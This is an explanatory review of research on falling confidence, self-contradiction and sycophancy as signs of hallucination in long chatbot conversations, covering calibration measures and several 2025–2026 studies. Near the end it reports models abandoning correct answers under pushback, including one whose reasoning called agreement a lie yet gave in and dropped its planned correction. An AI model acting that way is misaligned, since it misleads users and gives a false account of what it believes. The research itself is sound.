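# Falling confidence and self-contradiction as signs of hallucination in long conversations with language models

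## What confidence, contradiction and hallucination mean in a conversation

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Chatbots that run on these models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are statements presented as fact that are false or have no support. Readers often cannot check an answer on the spot, so researchers look for warning signs that need no outside source. Two possible signs in long conversations are that the model sounds less and less sure and that it contradicts itself.

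In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot when the footbridge in their town opened, and the chatbot answers 1911 without qualification. The user then asks who designed it. The chatbot names an engineer and mentions that the bridge "probably" opened in 1911. Finally, the user asks for a short timeline of the town, and the chatbot lists the opening as 1914 and notes that the date may be wrong. A turn is a user message and the reply to it. Over the three turns of this conversation, the chatbot hedged more heavily and changed the date.

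If both dates refer to the same event, at least one is false, and the user can tell this without knowing anything about the bridge. The contradiction doesn't show which date is wrong, and both might be. The hedging is much weaker evidence of an error, since a hedged statement can be true. If the chatbot had given 1911 three times without hedging, neither signal would have appeared, but 1911 could still have been wrong.

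### Hallucination, and why models guess

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed several times. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Later surveys separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which can't be verified from the source. A chatbot often has no source document, so *HalluLens* (2025) uses the user's input as the reference for intrinsic hallucinations and the training data for extrinsic ones. Under this definition, an answer that matches the training data but has since gone out of date is a factual error but not a hallucination.

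*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler definition of hallucinations, plausible falsehoods, which is close to the one used here. The preprint's successor in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds the word "confident", which makes hedged falsehoods harder to classify. "It opened in 1914" is a hallucination if the date is wrong, but "I would guess 1914" may not be. The *Nature* paper grades answers only as correct, incorrect or abstaining, and acknowledges that a fuller scheme would handle phrases such as "I would guess".

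Both versions explain why models guess. Pretraining, the initial training, fits a probability distribution to a large body of text. A model can learn the patterns of grammar and spelling, but no pattern connects one person's birthday to another's. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even when the data contain no errors. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

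Later training could teach a model to abstain, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Most benchmarks discourage abstaining because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more often.

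Kalai and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model answers twice independently, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. The wrong answers that remained had passed the consistency check. The check removed more wrong answers than right ones, but the model would still score lower on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy.

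### Four ways to read confidence

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty, or how much a model's answers to a question vary, from confidence, which concerns one particular answer. Confidence in an answer such as "1911" is a number between 0 and 1, and there are at least four ways to get it.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) presents a model with the question and its own full answer, requests a score from 0 to 100, and divides by 100. The result is called stated confidence, and it can be collected from any chatbot because the method needs only text. However, the scores bunch together at the high end. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten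 responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers also clustered at high confidence.

Someone with access to the model's internal numbers can skip the question and compute a score from the token probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, use the length-normalised form, for an answer of n tokens w₁ to wₙ:

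c = exp[ (1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | everything before wᵢ) ]

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 multiply to 0.36, and the cube root of 0.36 is about 0.71. Without the division by n, long answers would get tiny scores just for being long. The score still depends on wording as well as content. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which name the same man but split the probability between them. A model can therefore put nearly all its probability on one person while each way of naming him gets a low score.

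The same paper introduced a way around this, usually called P(True). After the model has answered, the researcher presents the question and the answer again, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability of the token for "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, such as those with capitals or a leading space. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that it often worked better when the prompt also contained several other answers the model had produced. They noted that models have a built-in bias, because they tend to find their own answers plausible. They also trained a separate score, P(IK) for "I know", which predicts success from the question alone and so cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad answer to the same question.

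Sampling agreement needs no self-assessment. The researcher generates m separate answers to one question and counts how many match the answer a:

c = (number of samples that match a) / m

If 14 of 20 samples give 1911, the confidence in 1911 is 0.7. In a conversation, the samples must all start from the same history, or the measure will also reflect changes in the history. Sentences are harder to match than years, so semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. Each confidence estimate requires m generations and is coarse, since 20 samples allow only 21 possible values.

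### Two things that look like falling confidence

Confidence decay is a fall, over successive turns, in the confidence attached to one claim. In the footbridge conversation, the model first gives the date as 1911, then as "probably 1911", and finally as 1914, with a warning that the date may be wrong. Only the change from "1911" to "probably 1911" is confidence decay, because the warning applies to 1914, which is a different claim. To find out whether confidence in 1911 kept falling, someone would have to ask about 1911 again at the third turn or compute its score there. Zhang, Yang and colleagues do something similar with guessing games. At every turn, they measure the confidence in the model's current guess and, separately, in the correct answer, which stays the same throughout.

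Average confidence can also drop because the questions get harder. Suppose a user asks about capital cities and then about local bridges, and the model's stated confidence falls from 95% to 60% without the model revising anything it said earlier. The lower confidence may be appropriate, since the questions about bridges are harder. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call a conversation "episodic" when each turn brings a subtask that a grader can assess on its own. Average confidence over such a conversation reflects both the difficulty of the questions and any effect of the conversation itself. To isolate the effect of the conversation, an experimenter has to follow one question across turns or ask the same questions at early and late positions.

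### Three places to find an inconsistency

A single response can contradict itself. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two passages as contradictory only if they cannot both be true and they concern the same object or quantity, under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same measurement convention. The response must also not withdraw either passage or offer it as an alternative. In one of the paper's examples, a reply first identifies an artefact as a bronze *zun* and then ends with "bronze *ding*" as the final answer (the two are different types of ancient Chinese vessel).

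The conditions rule out many apparent contradictions. If workers finished the footbridge in 1911 and the town opened it in 1914, a reply can correctly give both years. A reply that gives 1911 and then corrects it to 1914 doesn't count as a contradiction either, because it withdraws the first date, but one of the two dates was still false when the model produced it.

Contradictions between turns raise the same issues, but the conflicting passages are further apart. In a worked example from *SKG-Eval* (2026), a dialogue first contains the claim that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and then, at the fourth turn, the claim that it has no effect on metabolic rate. To find the conflict, the checker has to treat "metabolism" and "metabolic rate" as the same thing. Graders can also report conflicts that do not exist. *PICon* (2026), a framework for questioning chatbots that play a persona, therefore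 instructs its grader to prefer explicit statements over implied ones and, when a sentence can be read two ways, to choose the reading without a conflict.

A checker that looks at claims one by one, without the earlier dialogue, misses many contradictions between turns. *VISTA* (2025) tested this on 250 dialogues with such a contradiction and 250 without. Adding the full dialogue history raised F1 by 61.2 points in one comparison. F1 combines the share of contradictions found with the share of alarms that were correct.

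Separately generated answers can also disagree, but an ordinary user never sees this happen. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday on three separate attempts, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each reply was consistent on its own, and only comparing them exposes the guessing. At most one of several incompatible answers can be true, so k different dates contain at least k − 1 errors. Here, at least two of the three dates had to be wrong, and all three were, because his birthday is in the autumn.

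### Calibration and ranking

Calibration, one of two ways a confidence score can be good, is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70% rain. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of ten answers and six are right, its accuracy is 60%, which is 30 percentage points below its confidence.

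The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. The evaluator sorts N answers into groups, called bins, by confidence, and computes

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, and the accuracy and confidence are the averages within that bin. Suppose the same model also gives ten answers at 60%, of which six are right. That bin has no gap, and the ECE over all twenty answers is 15 points. The result depends somewhat on the binning. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, so small differences between ECE figures from different papers mean little.

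The four confidence measures can give very different calibration errors on the same answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared them on the first turn of a conversation, using trivia questions and two small open models from 2024. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was about 6 points with length-normalised token probability, 20 with sampling agreement, 22 with stated confidence and 23 with P(True). For Qwen2.5 7B, sampling agreement had the lowest error of the four, at 15 points, and stated confidence had the highest, at 44. A claim that a model is well calibrated should therefore name the measure. The group also computes the error separately at each turn.

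A confidence score can also be judged by how well it ranks answers. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes AUROC as the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the score ranks five correctly and fails only where the right answer has 60% and the wrong one has 70%. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

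Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its confidence is useless for finding its errors. In a hundred answers, 90 are right and 10 are wrong, which gives 900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The confidence is tied in every pair, so the AUROC is 0.5. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which scores never exceed 0.001 but rank every right answer above every wrong one. Their AUROC is 1, but anyone who read them as probabilities would badly misjudge the model.

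Milder versions of the first failure occur in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that temperature scaling, a common correction, lowered confidence on all questions alike. The ECE improved because average confidence moved closer to the accuracy, but the ranking remained poor. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for calibration, and its ECE fell with no gain in AUROC. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained a model to decide in advance which maths problems to attempt. It chose 82.4% of them, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

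Ranking matters more for catching hallucinations, and it applies to contradictions as well as to confidence. For example, a flawless contradiction detector might check 200 responses, half of which contain a false statement. If 30 of the 100 faulty responses contradict themselves and none of the clean ones do, the detector flags only those 30. The other 70 faulty responses tie with the clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

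## How stated certainty moves when nobody objects

A fall in confidence can flag a particular answer only if confidence doesn't fall in every long conversation. The cleanest way to check this is with a conversation in which the user neither disagrees nor adds any facts, so nearly all the text that accumulates is the model's own. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, ran this check on three commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

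Each model answered a question and then received four neutral follow-ups, such as requests to elaborate, give its key reasons or explain its reasoning step by step. As a control, the model answered the same question five times, each time in a new conversation. Harshavardhan prepared 150 questions, but cost limited the long conversations to 15 per model, five each on facts, technical problems and open-ended topics.

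Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points between the first turn and the fifth (p = 0.029, so chance alone would produce a change this large about 3% of the time). Harshavardhan had hypothesized that confidence would rise. It rose by 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither change was statistically significant. Claude's confidence fell by only 0.4 points across the five fresh conversations, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain its 3.2-point drop.

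### Five questions behind the Claude result

Claude's confidence didn't change on the factual questions and fell by 0.2 points on the technical ones. On the open-ended questions it fell by 9.4 points, from about 87% to about 78%. The three groups are the same size, so the five open-ended questions account for nearly all of the average drop. Those questions have no single right answer, so we can't tell whether 87% or 78% was the better figure. On factual questions, where a warning of hallucination would be most useful, all three models stayed close to full confidence for all five turns.

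The result is also statistically fragile, because Harshavardhan corrected for multiple tests only within each of the three models. Correcting across all three raises Claude's p-value to about 0.087, above the usual limit of 0.05. The confidence figures for the first and fifth turns supposedly come from the follow-up "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?", but that follow-up appears only once per conversation, at a random position, so it's unclear where the other figures come from. The question also isn't especially neutral, since it asks the model to name a weak point.

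The calibration results are harder to believe. In Gemini's control condition, the expected calibration error fell from 0.327 the first time the model answered the questions to 0.005 the second time, and it stayed near zero through the fifth. Harshavardhan interprets this as natural improvement through repeated exposure to a question. But each repetition started in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the earlier ones, so the second should differ from the first only by random variation.

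A scoring artefact would explain the numbers. Gemini's stated confidence rose by only 0.2 points between the first and last repetitions, so the accuracy scores must have changed. If a model is almost certain of all 15 answers and the grader marks the five open-ended ones wrong, the ECE is about 5/15, or 0.333. If the grader marks those five right, or leaves them out, the ECE is close to zero. This is an inference from the published figures, but the long conversations also fit it. All three models had a high ECE at turns 1, 3 and 5 and a lower one at turns 2 and 4. GPT-5.2's were 0.355, 0.196, 0.484, 0.059 and 0.629. It's hard to see why a conversation would make models from three companies badly calibrated on odd-numbered turns. Harshavardhan acknowledges that the swings come mainly from the open-ended questions, where right-or-wrong scoring may be noisy. The claim that GPT-5.2's calibration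 error nearly doubled over five turns therefore deserves little weight.

### Three proposed causes

Harshavardhan suggests three ways a conversation could change a model's confidence without any objection. First, repetition could raise confidence, because the model treats a claim it has already made as better supported. Second, the model's earlier answers could come to make up most of the text before each new reply, so that their tone carries over. Third, a model trained on human conversation may have learned to add qualifications when someone keeps asking for more.

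The study doesn't test these three causes separately. After seeing the results, Harshavardhan attributes Claude's fall in confidence to modesty and GPT-5.2's slight rise to repetition. But since one cause raises confidence, one lowers it and one preserves the earlier tone, together they could explain almost any outcome. Harshavardhan recommends varying how much of the earlier answers remains in the conversation, which would test these explanations. If learned modesty is responsible, for example, confidence should still fall when the model sees four requests for elaboration but not its own replies to them.

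### A larger test on open models

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used 200 questions per dataset and a single follow-up in most conversations. In one version, the user asked the model to answer again and not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. In another, the user told the model it was correct and asked it to repeat the answer. On trivia questions, the stated confidence of Qwen2.5 7B fell by 10 points after either message. Its accuracy fell by only 2.5 to 3 points because it rarely changed its answers.

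On the same turns, by contrast, the length-normalised token probability rose by 14 points and P(True) changed by less than one. A researcher could therefore report that confidence fell, rose or barely changed, depending on the measure. Tran argues that the token probability mostly reflects how fluently the model repeats itself, and that repeating an answer is easier once it is already in the conversation.

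The fall in stated confidence did not appear in other models. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, became more confident after both messages. The 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 also became slightly more confident after the user agreed with them. Tran set aside the figures for Llama 3 8B as untrustworthy because they clustered at zero.

Tran attributes the fall in Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence mostly to the number of turns, but one of the paper's comparisons counts against that. When the follow-up was just "Again, briefly.", confidence fell by one point instead of ten at the same turn. The wording evidently matters, though not in an obvious way, since praise lowered confidence as much as the longer request to answer again.

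Most of Tran's results, including these, are exploratory. The models are also small and older than the ones in Harshavardhan's study, and none is a closed commercial model, so these results don't directly test the Claude finding. They do make it unlikely that confidence falls as a general rule, since even different sizes of Qwen2.5 behave differently.

### Conversations that reveal clues

There is no particular reason to expect confidence to change after neutral follow-ups. Zhang and colleagues, from Cambridge and Fudan universities, built conversations in which it should change. In their guessing games, one model knows a secret object or city and gives a hint at each turn. A second model guesses and indicates whether other answers would still fit. The group kept a dialogue only if the second model eventually found the answer and ruled out the alternatives, which left 226 objects and 223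 cities. They then had four open models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, read these fixed dialogues and guess at every turn. In one dialogue, the clues after four turns are that the city is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. The answer is Bogor in Indonesia, but many other cities still fit.

Two existing datasets of quiz questions, GRACE and TrickMe, work in a similar way, with clues that start obscure and become easier. In principle, the first clue is already enough to identify a single answer.

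The group sets two requirements for a good confidence score. The first is calibration at every level of information. Turn i of a dialogue with L turns has the information level i/L, so the third turn of six and the sixth turn of twelve both count as 0.5. The evaluator sorts all turns into B bins by this level and computes

InfoECE = (1/B) · Σ_b |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where the accuracy and confidence are averages within bin b. The ordinary ECE groups answers by their confidence, whereas InfoECE groups them by how far the dialogue has progressed. It can therefore miss errors that cancel out. If one bin contains a wrong answer at 80% and a right answer at 20%, average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, and the gap is zero.

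The second requirement is that confidence should rise as clues arrive. Kendall's τ measures this by comparing every pair of turns in a dialogue:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / [L(L − 1)/2]

If confidence at four successive turns is 40%, 60%, 50% and 90%, it rises in five of the six pairs of turns and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. τ is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and 0 if it never changes.

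Besides the usual measures, the group tried a new one called P(Sufficient). The evaluator shows the model the clues and its guess, asks whether the clues are enough to establish that exact answer, and records the probability of "yes". For P(True), the evaluator asks only whether the guess is right. A lucky guess should get a low P(Sufficient) score as long as other cities still fit the clues.

The measures give different results from one another for the two larger models on the city game. Llama 3.1 70B guessed correctly on 18.6% of turns and Qwen2.5 72B on 16.1%. The last two columns come from a separate experiment, in which the researchers added either an empty turn or a real clue.

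| Model and measure | InfoECE (points) | τ | Change after an empty turn (points) | Change after a real clue (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, stated confidence | 65.5 | 0.17 | +2.4 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, sampling agreement | 56.9 | 0.03 | +0.8 | +19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, P(True) | 80.0 | 0.03 | 0.0 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, P(Sufficient) | 5.3 | 0.82 | −11.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, stated confidence | 67.0 | 0.53 | −3.3 | +6.4 |
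| Qwen2.5 72B, sampling agreement | 68.9 | 0.13 | −0.1 | +11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, P(True) | 57.6 | 0.55 | +14.6 | +29.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, P(Sufficient) | 28.3 | 0.84 | −11.8 | −13.0 |

Every measure except P(Sufficient) was off by more than 50 points, because the models were highly confident but wrong most of the time. Confidence can also rise in the right order and still be at the wrong level. On the object game, the stated confidence of Qwen2.5 72B had a τ of 0.68 but an InfoECE of 48 points.

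P(Sufficient) did not always have the lowest error. For Llama 3.1 8B on the object game, its InfoECE was 41 points, against 18 for sampling agreement. Sampling agreement also had the lowest error for that model on both sets of quiz questions. The most impressive figure for P(Sufficient), an error of 5.3 points for Llama 3.1 70B on cities, is also in doubt. An appendix gives it as 34.7 points, and the values for the two Llama models appear to be swapped there.

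Confidence in the correct answer, which the group measured separately, usually rose more steadily. For example, P(Sufficient) had a τ of 0.94 with Qwen2.5 72B on cities. But a user who doesn't know the correct answer can't track this measure and has only the model's confidence in its current guess.

### Turns that add nothing

A confidence score might rise with each clue only because the conversation is getting longer. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real clue with one that gave no useful information. In the city game, the replacement said that the city has buildings, or that it has roads. In the object game, one of the replacement questions was "Is it what it is?" They wrote that a score that tracks information should barely change after such a turn.

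Confidence changed significantly after an empty turn, which gave the model no new information, in 18 of 40 comparisons across models, measures and games. It did so after a real clue in 27. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about two such changes. After empty turns, P(True) for Qwen2.5 72B on cities rose from 51.98 to 66.59, while P(Sufficient) for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 14.27 to 2.97.

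Zhang and colleagues describe P(Sufficient) as penalising uninformative turns, and take the fall in the second result as confirmation that it tracks evidence and not the number of turns. The fall does show that the score doesn't simply rise with each turn. But they started with a different standard, under which the best result was no change.

An ideal reasoner would not have moved. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, set out the relevant principle.

 

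A reasoner who updates by the rules of probability can't predict the direction of their own next change of mind. Anyone who expects to be 80% confident tomorrow already has grounds to be 80% confident today. In symbols, if b is the current belief and Δb the next change in it,

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p between 0 and 1

An empty turn leaves every probability unchanged. Every city has buildings, so the reply is equally likely whichever city is the answer. The answer to the sufficiency question shouldn't change either, because the old clues support Bogor just as well as they did a turn earlier. Repeated guessing may partly justify a change in confidence, since the models guess again at each turn. If an empty turn leads to a new guess, the two averages concern different answers.

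The same table shows a second problem for P(Sufficient). For Qwen2.5 72B on cities, it fell by 13.0 points after a real clue, slightly more than after an empty one, so a fall could not be used to tell whether the model had learned anything. This may be an exception, since P(Sufficient) rose after a real clue in the other seven comparisons.

Presenting the same information in a different format also changed the models' confidence. Zhang and colleagues condensed the clues from each dialogue into a short summary and asked the models to guess from it. Accuracy barely changed, but P(Sufficient) for Qwen2.5 7B on the object game dropped from 63% to 13%, while the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 70B on cities rose from 81% to 88%.

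He and colleagues turned the principle into a test that needs no answer key. They had a judge model estimate a model's belief at the start and end of its reasoning, and fitted the line

Δb = β₁ · b + β₀ + ε

where ε is the leftover error. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If it is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves up by 5 points more, on average, than one that starts at 30%. On forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers, they found positive scores across many models, which they call belief entrenchment: the models tended to move further towards the side they already favoured. Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts.

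This is some evidence against the idea that models generally lose confidence when left to themselves, but it isn't conclusive because the score isn't designed to detect a uniform decline. If every belief fell by five points, the principle would be violated, but the slope would be zero and the fall would show up only in β₀. Entrenchment isn't universal either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same score to reasoning models searching for good biochemical candidates and ruled out entrenchment. The models seemed to overwrite most of their prior belief at the first step.

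### When confidence ought to fall

New evidence can lower confidence even when it is true and helpful. Suppose a reasoner gives Bogor 60%, Chiang Mai 30% and a third city 10%, and then hears a clue that is twice as likely for Chiang Mai as for the other two. The weights become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, which puts Bogor and Chiang Mai at about 46% each. Confidence in the best guess has dropped by 14 points, even though the reasoner updated correctly. Kendall's τ would count this as a falling pair. In a game where the clues lead to the answer, it is reasonable to expect confidence to rise on average, but not at every turn.

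A model can also run into a difficulty while elaborating. It might answer a maths problem with 95% confidence and then, when the user asks for the steps, reach one it can't justify. Lower confidence is then appropriate, even without new outside information, because the model has done work it hadn't done before. The principle about predictable changes still applies across many questions. Working through the steps should sometimes confirm the answer and raise confidence, so if elaboration reliably lowers it, the initial figures were too high.

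Elaboration can also add claims to an answer. A one-line reply may contain one claim, while a page of explanation may contain ten. If each is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A model that rates its whole answer should then become less confident, even though no single claim has become less likely. This could partly explain what happened with Claude's open-ended answers, since the follow-ups kept prompting it to say more.

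A fall in confidence improves calibration only if the model was overconfident to begin with. In Tran's trivia experiment, Qwen2.5 7B started with an average stated confidence of 28% and an accuracy of 59%, so the ten-point drop moved its confidence further below its accuracy. The same drop would improve the calibration of a model that had the same accuracy but started at 95% confidence. A uniform drop wouldn't help a user find the false answers in either case, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

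## How an objection lowers certainty in an answer

Objections can change a model's confidence in an answer a lot, while neutral follow-ups don't move it in any consistent direction. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why a language model can seem stubborn about an answer and then drop it as soon as someone disagrees. They gave models advice and stated how reliable it was, which let them calculate how far confidence should fall.

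### An adviser that didn't exist

Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is (a) 16.8 or (b) 25.3. In the second, the researchers told it that another language model, trained on the same data and right 70% of the time, had picked (a). The first model could then change its answer. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could choose its advice.

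The experiment varied three things. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it, or was blank ("xx"). The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 100% in steps of ten points. The transcript either showed the model its own first answer or had "xx" in its place. This gave 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 conditions, and the main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each.

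The group measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the tokens for the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. They always tracked confidence in the option the model chose first, even if it later switched, so a fall in this measure counts as confidence decay.

The model changed its mind in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21, although a model's own earlier answer adds no new information. When the advice was blank and the answer was visible, the model never switched.

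Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. To test whether the model was just copying the visible answer without rereading the question, they asked which of two numbers was even and presented the wrong number as the model's earlier choice. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer, so it was still processing the question. In another test, they attributed the visible answer to a different model, and the bias disappeared. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar bias in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

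### How far confidence should fall

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.80 in option (b), and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks (a). If (b) is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.30. If (a) is correct, the adviser got it right, which has a probability of 0.70. Assuming the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule gives

P(b | adviser picks a) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

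Confidence should fall by about 0.17, and (b) is still the better answer.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence after opposing advice by 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example, an update of that size would lower confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would switch to (a). The 2.58 is an average over many trials, so the example illustrates the scale of the error but doesn't predict what happens to any one answer. After supporting advice, the model changed its confidence by 1.095 times as much as it should have, which is nearly right.

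The model's switching thresholds show the same overreaction. With two options, a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule should change its answer only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma switched at least half the time until its confidence reached 0.96. The threshold was 0.92 for a 60% adviser and 0.77 for a 50% adviser. The last figure is the strangest, because the prompt stated that 50% was random chance, so that adviser's opposition shouldn't have changed anything.

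### When the earlier answer stays visible

In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier answer stays in the conversation, so both effects apply. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that opposing advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have when the answer was visible, after they subtracted the boost from seeing it. In the example, the objection would lower confidence by 0.34 and the visible answer would raise it by about 0.21, leaving it near 0.67. This is close to the correct 0.63 only because the two errors offset each other.

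The group measured the average gap between each model's final confidence and the Bayesian value. Positive numbers mean overconfidence and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Model | Blank advice, answer hidden | Blank advice, answer visible | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.001 | +0.210 | −0.300 | +0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.079 | +0.144 | −0.338 | +0.007 |
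| GPT-4o | −0.154 | +0.136 | −0.312 | −0.250 |

When the answer is visible, the effects nearly cancel for the two Gemma models but not for GPT-4o. GPT-4o changed its answer in 83.8% of the trials with opposing advice even when it could see its earlier answer, compared with 39.2% for Gemma 3 12B. So an objection in a normal chat doesn't always leave a model's confidence close to where it should be. As with InfoECE, errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in these averages.

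All three models are now old, and real users rarely state their own accuracy. But the experiment shows that a model's confidence can fall much too far even when it has every number needed to calculate the right update.

### Doubt or deference

A user who types "Are you sure?" offers no evidence and no alternative answer. If the model's confidence then falls, the model may have checked its answer and found a problem. But it may also have learned in training that people prefer agreement, in which case the lower confidence is mostly a response to the user's displeasure. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

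Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, so their reasoning can be compared with their answers. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested such models with eight turns of pushback. In the models that reasoned well, the most common failure was that the written reasoning stayed correct throughout but the final answer changed to a wrong one.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in longer arguments. In one of them, a simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, and it held to this for several turns before agreeing with the user at turn 12. In its reasoning for that turn, the model called agreement a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Across the models whose reasoning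 the group could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed replies where the model gave in. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model arrives at its reply, but these cases are hard to interpret as a loss of confidence in the fact.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the confidence a model reports depends more on its commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is right. An objection could therefore lower reported confidence by weakening that commitment, even if it gives no information about whether the answer is right.

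Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, dispute the idea that models are mainly trying to please the user. They added a false claim to multiple-choice questions and varied its source. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. The user's claim shifted answers about as much when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would see it. On this account, models treat any claim in the conversation as evidence and give the user's claim too much weight.

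I find this persuasive for objections that propose a different answer, since Shapira and colleagues tested that kind. It may not apply to a bare "Are you sure?"

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversations with and without a single line of pushback to isolate its effect. On moral questions, how much a model changed when the user stated the opposite opinion did not predict how much it changed when the user merely challenged the answer (the two rankings of ten commercial models had a correlation of about zero). GPT-5-mini, for example, changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge.

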